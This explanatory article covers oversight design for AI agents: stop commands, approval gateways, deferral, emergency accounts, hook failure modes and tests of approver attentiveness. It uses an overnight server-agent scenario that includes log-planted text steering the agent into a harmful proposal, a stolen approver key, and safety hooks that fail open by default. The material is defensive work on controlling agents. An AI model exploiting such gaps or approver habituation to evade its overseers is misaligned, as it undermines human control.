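Approvals should be hard to forge even if that makes them slower, but a stop command has to work quickly for whoever sees the danger. On Polish railways, a stop command is very easy to send. The "radio-stop" system applies the emergency brakes of trains in the area when it receives a certain radio signal. The signal has no encryption or authentication, and instructions for producing it are public.

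On the night of 25 August 2023, someone transmitted the stop signal in north-western Poland and delayed more than 20 trains. More false stops followed around the country that weekend, and railway staff heard the Russian anthem and a speech by Vladimir Putin over their radios. Police arrested two men in Białystok, one of them a police officer, over three false stops in the north-east (Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023)). The Polish security website Niebezpiecznik objected to calling this hacking, because the senders had not needed to break into anything.

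Officials disagreed about how dangerous the false stop signals were. The head of the track operator, PKP PLK, said that after one, the dispatcher and driver check with each other and the train leaves within minutes (Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń Radio Stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok*). But Poland's internal security agency, ABW (2025), said that a man arrested after stopping trains on bridges in Wrocław for over a year had risked a large-scale disaster. Even if one brief halt is safe, staff who get frequent false signals could start to treat real ones as pranks.

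Replacing the old system has been slow. In a letter to parliament, the infrastructure ministry said it could not be switched off entirely until digital radio was running, and gave no date for that (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury (2025)). The ministry plans digital radio for about 13,800 km of track, but by February 2026 it covered about 1,500 km, according to PKP PLK's *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026).

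American railways have a similar problem. The radio link between the front and rear of many trains uses a code that detects transmission errors but does not prove who sent a message, so an attacker could send a brake command. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* (2025) reported no known case. Including authentication from the start is much cheaper than replacing equipment later, which here involves about 25,000 locomotive units and 45,000 devices at the rear of trains, according to OODA Loop's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*.

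A check can also reject a genuine command. If a railway has 50 real emergencies a year and the check wrongly blocks one stop command in 1,000, it will block a real emergency stop every 20 years on average. A digital network can also fail as a whole. On 23 June 2026, a fault in Germany's digital railway radio halted trains across the country for about two hours (Rzeczpospolita's *Tajemnicza awaria w Niemczech. Przestały jeździć pociągi* (2026)).

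Many people can hold the right to stop an AI agent, each with their own key, and none should need anyone else's consent. If somebody misuses a key, the owner can cancel it without affecting anyone else's ability to stop the agent. A physical button on a machine needs no key, because the person has to be there to press it. Restarting should require normal approval. For a car, "stop" must mean reaching a safe state, since otherwise one stolen key could halt a whole fleet in traffic.

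### Emergency-access accounts

Organisations that use an approval system need another way in when the approval service breaks. Many keep an *emergency-access account*, or "break-glass" account, which works without the usual login service or approvers. Microsoft advises customers of its cloud login service to keep at least two.

An emergency account is attractive to attackers because it bypasses the controls described above. An attacker may even cause an outage so that using the account looks normal. The safest emergency account therefore has very few permissions. If it can only stop agents and restore the approval service, someone who steals it can cause disruption but can't send themselves money. Payments the owner didn't permit in advance then have to wait until the approval service is restored.

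Companies can keep the account's key on a hardware device in a safe that takes two people to open. Every use of the key should alert several people through a channel that does not depend on the broken service, and the company should replace the key afterwards. Opening the safe may add an hour to an outage at night. If downtime costs the company $5,000 an hour, it loses that much each time. Staff also have to practise using the account, because a key that nobody has used for two years may have expired.

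## How would a complete design for an AI agent work, and how could it be tested?

A company that wants these protections would probably build them on an existing agent platform, which already handles pauses, time limits and approval requests. The platform's default settings determine what happens when an answer comes late or not at all.

### How platforms wait for an answer

A program left running for two days while it waits for an approval may be lost if the server restarts, so platforms save the task and stop it. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, developers should treat an approval as a pause in the same task, not as a new message. OpenAI's software returns a list of the tool calls that need a decision, along with a snapshot of the task that the developer can store and reload later (OpenAI's *Results and state*).

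Temporal sells software that keeps long tasks running through crashes. In the sample program in Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, a paused agent uses no computing power and can wait indefinitely, but the program is set to cancel the action if nobody answers within five minutes. The timer survives a crash. Each decision has to carry the identifier of the waiting request, so a late "yes" to an old request cannot approve a new one.

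Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes waits of months or longer. In its example, an employee's expense claim waits up to seven days for approval. The approver gets a reminder after 4 hours, and the request goes to a manager after 24 hours. If the seven days expire, the developer chooses whether to escalate or reject the request.

Cloudflare also handles agents that write a short program to call several tools. When one call needs approval, the platform records the call and its arguments and stops the program. After approval, it reruns the program from the start but takes the results of finished calls from a log instead of repeating them. Without the log, an e-mail sent before the pause would go out twice. The audit of agent runtimes described earlier found that five systems had a similar fault and could run an approved action again from an old snapshot.

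In Claude Code, a company can add a hook that checks each tool call and can block it. According to Anthropic's documentation, if the hook crashes or times out, Claude Code by default continues with its normal permission rules. A mistyped file path therefore disables the check, although the user sees an error notice. This default is reasonable for a hook that only records statistics, but not for one that protects a live database. Setting the "onFailure" option to "block" makes Claude Code block the tool call when the hook fails.

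### Advice from cloud providers

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions run without approval. Medium-risk actions also run without approval, but the system notifies the operator. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. AWS recommends that the gateway enforce these tiers and that an automatic filter remove clear policy violations before a person sees them. It also advises companies to monitor how many requests are waiting.

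The same action can deserve different treatment at different times, so AWS recommends also considering how often, at what hour and from where the agent makes a request. Under its guidance, an approver can give standing approval for a routine operation, but only for a specific command, pattern of arguments or resource, not for a whole type of operation.

AWS leaves the customer to decide how many reviewers to have and how long to wait before trying a second one. A company should choose backups who are likely to be available when the first reviewer is not, such as engineers who work a different shift.

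Microsoft sells an agent that manages servers in its Azure cloud. In Review mode, the agent immediately runs commands that only read information, but needs approval for commands that change something, such as a restart (Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*). In Autonomous mode, it acts first and reports afterwards. Microsoft's *Run Modes* recommends Review mode for production systems and critical infrastructure. Even for approved commands, the agent also needs access rights to the server.

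Dividing an agent's actions into those that read and those that change something is easy to understand, but it groups blocking an attack with deleting a database. Blocking an attack may be useless after a ten-minute delay, while deleting a database can usually wait for days.

### Deferring an action

The AARM specification, which Errico published in February 2026, lets a gateway *defer* an action when it can't tell whether the action is safe, suspending it until more information arrives. A refusal ends the request, but a deferred request can still be permitted or refused. Deferral also differs from asking a person, because software may be able to find the missing information.

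In Errico's example, an agent starts to replace a credential (a password or key that a program uses to log in) outside the usual maintenance hours. The replacement may be legitimate, but nothing in the session explains it. The gateway could check for an open security alert before deciding.

Under the specification, a gateway must defer when a rule depends on a fact the gateway doesn't have yet, or when two rules of equal priority conflict. If it scores its own confidence, it must also defer when the score is too low. It does not defer forbidden actions. It refuses them whatever the context, and Errico counts deleting a production database among them.

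Any action that needs the result of a deferred one must also wait, but unrelated work should continue. If the information doesn't arrive in time, the gateway refuses the deferred action by default. To prevent an endless backlog, it also caps the number of deferred actions and refuses new ones above the cap. A compromised agent could fill the cap with unclear requests to block legitimate work, but separate caps for each type of action would limit the damage.

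Refusing an action at the deadline is wrong when the action would prevent harm. Errico's rules suit replacing a credential, but an agent responding to an attack on a website needs permission in advance.

### An agent that runs servers overnight

Suppose an online shop loses $20,000 an hour when it is offline. An AI agent looks after its servers from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. The approvers are an engineer on call, a backup and a manager. The gateway holds the server passwords and sits in the same data centre as the servers, so it can still enforce the rules if the link to the approvers fails. Approvers read a card written by the gateway and sign on their own phones.

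The shop authorizes restarts and traffic blocks in advance, under a four-hour lease that the gateway renews every ten minutes. All figures here are illustrative.

| Action | Approval rule | Approvers | Time limit | Without contact | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs | Always allowed, with passwords hidden | None | None | Continues | Reading changes nothing |
| Restart a service | Six a night allowed in advance | None for the first six, then one | Four-hour lease; 15 minutes to approve an extra restart | Only what remains of the six, until the lease ends | A restart is brief, and a crashed service loses sales |
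| Block hostile traffic | Allowed in advance if it affects at most 1% of customers | None within the limit, one above it | Four-hour lease; each block ends after 30 minutes unless the attack continues | Same limit, until the lease ends | Waiting lets the attack continue |
| Replace a credential | Approval each time, at most one an hour | One | 15 minutes, then 15 more for the backup, then refusal | No replacement, but the agent may suspend certain credentials | A mistake can lock out a program that the shop needs |
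| Delete a database | Approval, then a 48-hour wait in which any approver can cancel | Two of three | 24 hours to approve | No deletion, and the 48-hour clock stops | Deletion can wait, and a mistake may be permanent |

If a restarted service hasn't responded within two minutes, the gateway switches to a standby copy, so six restarts can take the shop offline for at most 12 minutes and cost $4,000. The gateway also keeps a list of addresses that the agent may never block, including the shop's payment provider and the approvers' own connection.

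Blocking hostile traffic is the clearest case for acting without waiting for approval. If an engineer takes 15 minutes to wake up and answer, an attack that takes the shop offline costs $5,000 in that time. A mistaken block costs at most $100, or 1% of 30 minutes' sales. By the earlier ask-or-act reasoning, asking first would be worthwhile only if the agent raised more than 50 false alarms for every real attack, even if the engineer never made a mistake.

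Deletion is the opposite case. If an unused database costs $50 a day to keep, the 48-hour wait costs $100. If a wrong deletion would cost $500,000, the wait pays for itself if it prevents one mistake in 5,000 deletions. Even a database leaking customer data rarely needs immediate deletion, because an engineer can disconnect it from the network first. A company that seldom deletes databases could follow Errico and forbid the agent to delete them.

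### One night with three failures

At 1:10 a.m. the agent finds in the logs that someone has used the reporting program's credential from an unknown address. It asks to replace the credential. The gateway defers the request while it checks whether the address belongs to the company. It doesn't, so the gateway asks the engineer on call to approve the replacement. The engineer is asleep, so after 15 minutes the gateway alerts the backup, who approves it at 1:35.

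During those 25 minutes the agent can read logs, restart services and block the unknown address. It can also suspend the reporting credential, because the shop can do without sales reports for a night. At worst, then, the slow answer delays a report. A thief may have copied data before 1:10, and the design can't undo that. Someone who can write false log entries could also trick the agent into suspending a credential that nobody has stolen.

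The slow answer would be much more serious if the thief had the checkout program's credential. The agent may not suspend that credential because the shop can't take orders without it. The thief could use it until 1:35 and, at worst, steal all the data it can reach. The company can reduce that loss by giving the checkout program access to less data, which also helps when approvers answer quickly.

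At 2:00 a.m. the link to the approvers fails for two hours. The gateway last renewed the lease at 1:50 or later, so the lease lasts until at least 5:50. The agent can still restart services and block traffic within its limits, but cannot replace credentials. Two approvers had already agreed to delete an old database after a 48-hour wait, which was due to end at 3:00. The gateway pauses the wait because nobody can cancel the deletion during the outage, so the deletion will run at 5:00 at the earliest.

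Even if an attacker controls the agent throughout the outage, six restarts and two hours of wrong blocks cost at most $4,400. The agent's limits could cost more: if a fault that no restart can fix takes the shop offline at 2:00, nobody can approve a different repair until 4:00, and the shop loses $40,000. The design also can't stop an attack from addresses that more than 1% of customers share. Giving the agent wider powers would help in both cases but would raise the $4,400 maximum. A second link to the approvers would reduce the risk without adding any powers.

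At 4:30 a.m. a thief takes over the backup's account. The gateway also requires a signature from the phone for any approval, but the thief has stolen the phone and can unlock it. The thief can approve the agent's proposals but can't make any. However, text that the thief planted in the logs leads the agent to propose replacing the checkout credential. The thief approves the proposal, the checkout program can't log in with its old credential, and the shop stops taking orders.

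The thief never sees the new credential because the gateway creates and stores it. The hourly limit prevents a second replacement before 5:30. The thief can also stop the agent, but can't delete a database without another approver and a 48-hour wait.

The gateway reports every approval to all three approvers through a separate channel. If the engineer notices at 4:45, cancels the backup's account and needs 30 minutes to repair the checkout, the shop loses $15,000. If nobody notices until the day shift arrives at 6:00 and takes 30 minutes to fix it, it loses $40,000. Cancelling the account also voids every approval it gave, so if the backup was one of the two people who approved the database deletion, that request must start again.

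The design doesn't protect the shop from a thief who controls two approvers' phones while nobody watches for 48 hours. It also doesn't protect against someone who takes over the gateway, which holds every password and enforces every limit. Errico acknowledges the same weakness in AARM.

### Testing the design

The loss figures are reliable only if the limits work as written. In September 2026, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues proposed a standard way to state and test such limits in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. A profile records how independently an agent works, its setting, the actions it may take and the controls around it. A company can test these statements itself or hire an independent assessor. One failed safety requirement blocks the profile, even if the agent's average performance is good. The profile expires after a set time or a major change, such as a new model,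 so the tests have to be repeatable.

Engineers can test an outage by disconnecting the gateway from the approvers, first in a copy of the system and then in the live system on a quiet night with staff standing by. They should check that a seventh restart fails and that the deletion clock stops. The cut must last more than four hours to show whether the lease ends. Engineers should also test cutting only the return path, so that requests reach the approvers' phones but answers don't reach the gateway. An approver may then believe they have approved an action that the gateway is still holding.

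A simpler test checks what happens when a safeguard fails. For a Claude Code hook, Anthropic suggests leaving out the hook's file and asking the agent to run a harmless command, such as listing files. If "onFailure" is set to "block", the command should fail.

**Bursts of requests.** A test could send 60 requests at once to the engineer and the backup while both are awake. If each answer takes a minute, the two can handle 30 before the first 15-minute limit. Urgent requests should come first, and any left unanswered should expire without running. The test should also include a stop command, which must work immediately however long the queue is.

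Hsu and colleagues use the term "habituation testing" for planting requests that contain an error among real ones. A planted request might name the wrong program's credential. It is harmless because the system blocks it even if the approver says yes.

Estimating precisely how often an approver misses mistakes takes many tests with planted errors. If an approver catches all 20 planted errors, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 catches without a miss. An agent that asks for approval twice a night makes only about 300 real requests in five months, so adding 299 tests over that period would make about half of the requests fake. Approvers would learn to expect errors and look more carefully than usual. A small company will therefore have to accept a rough estimate.

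**Stolen-key drills.** A tester uses a spare approver's key to approve a harmless request at night, without warning the other approvers. The company measures how long they take to notice and cancel the key, then checks that the key no longer works. In the example above, noticing at 4:45 instead of 6:00 saved $25,000, so these times matter as much as the spending limits. The tester should repeat the drill with the gateway offline, because the cancellation can't reach it then and only the key's expiry can stop a thief.

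Hsu and colleagues include network failures and delayed handovers in their proposed test scenarios, but they report no results. AI agents can respond differently to the same task, so one successful run proves little. A mistake that happens in 5% of runs has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten runs.

### What approval records can show

Hsu and colleagues classify an agent by what its approvers actually do. If a company says that a person approves every important action, but its records show that people accept requests by reflex, the agent's profile should describe it as working on its own and only sometimes asking for help.

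| Measure | What it records | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Approval latency | Time from request to answer | Tried on records of code reviews |
| Rejection rate | Share of requests that people refuse | Tried on code reviews and Claude Code prompts |
| Edit rate | Share of proposals that people change before approving | Proposed; the code-review study counted comments and requests for changes instead |
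| Habituation tests | Share of planted errors that people catch | Tried once with Anthropic's paid testers; proposed as a routine check |
| Handover performance | How quickly and safely a person takes over when the agent asks for help | Studied with drivers of partly automated cars; proposed for AI agents |

For handovers, Hsu and colleagues would measure whether the agent asks for help at the right moment, how soon someone acknowledges the request, and how long that person needs to take competent control. They would also record what information the person receives and what the agent does in the meantime. An engineer who acknowledges an alert in one minute may need another 20 to understand the fault, so the acknowledgement time alone would be misleading.

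The best evidence on approval records comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a study of 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly judged code written by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on the code fell by 22% from people's first reviews to their last, while the median time to a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

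These reviewers took longer to answer, but Yu and colleagues think they probably spent less of that time examining code. The measured time includes waiting in a queue, so a company that used it to judge thoroughness could be misled. A gateway that serves its own approval page can separate waiting from reviewing by recording when the approver opens the request and when they answer.

The falling number of comments suggests, but doesn't prove, that reviewers became less attentive. Approval of code written by people did not rise over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. However, the AI agents may have improved, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code. Planting errors in that code would help to show whether reviewers became less attentive.

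A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), looked for early warnings in the wording of review comments. Hand-picked signs of low effort did not provide a useful warning. Comparing the meaning of whole sentences worked better, but only partly achieved the goal. This method would also be hard to apply to the server agent, because its approvers mostly tap a button without commenting.

No one has established what rejection rate or reading time shows that an approver is paying attention. Hsu and colleagues leave those thresholds to field trials, and ask whether habituation tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work. They also call for labour protections and safeguards against using the results to punish staff. An approver who expects punishment for missing a planted error may start refusing anything unfamiliar, which could include a 3 a.m. repair that would bring the shop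 back online.
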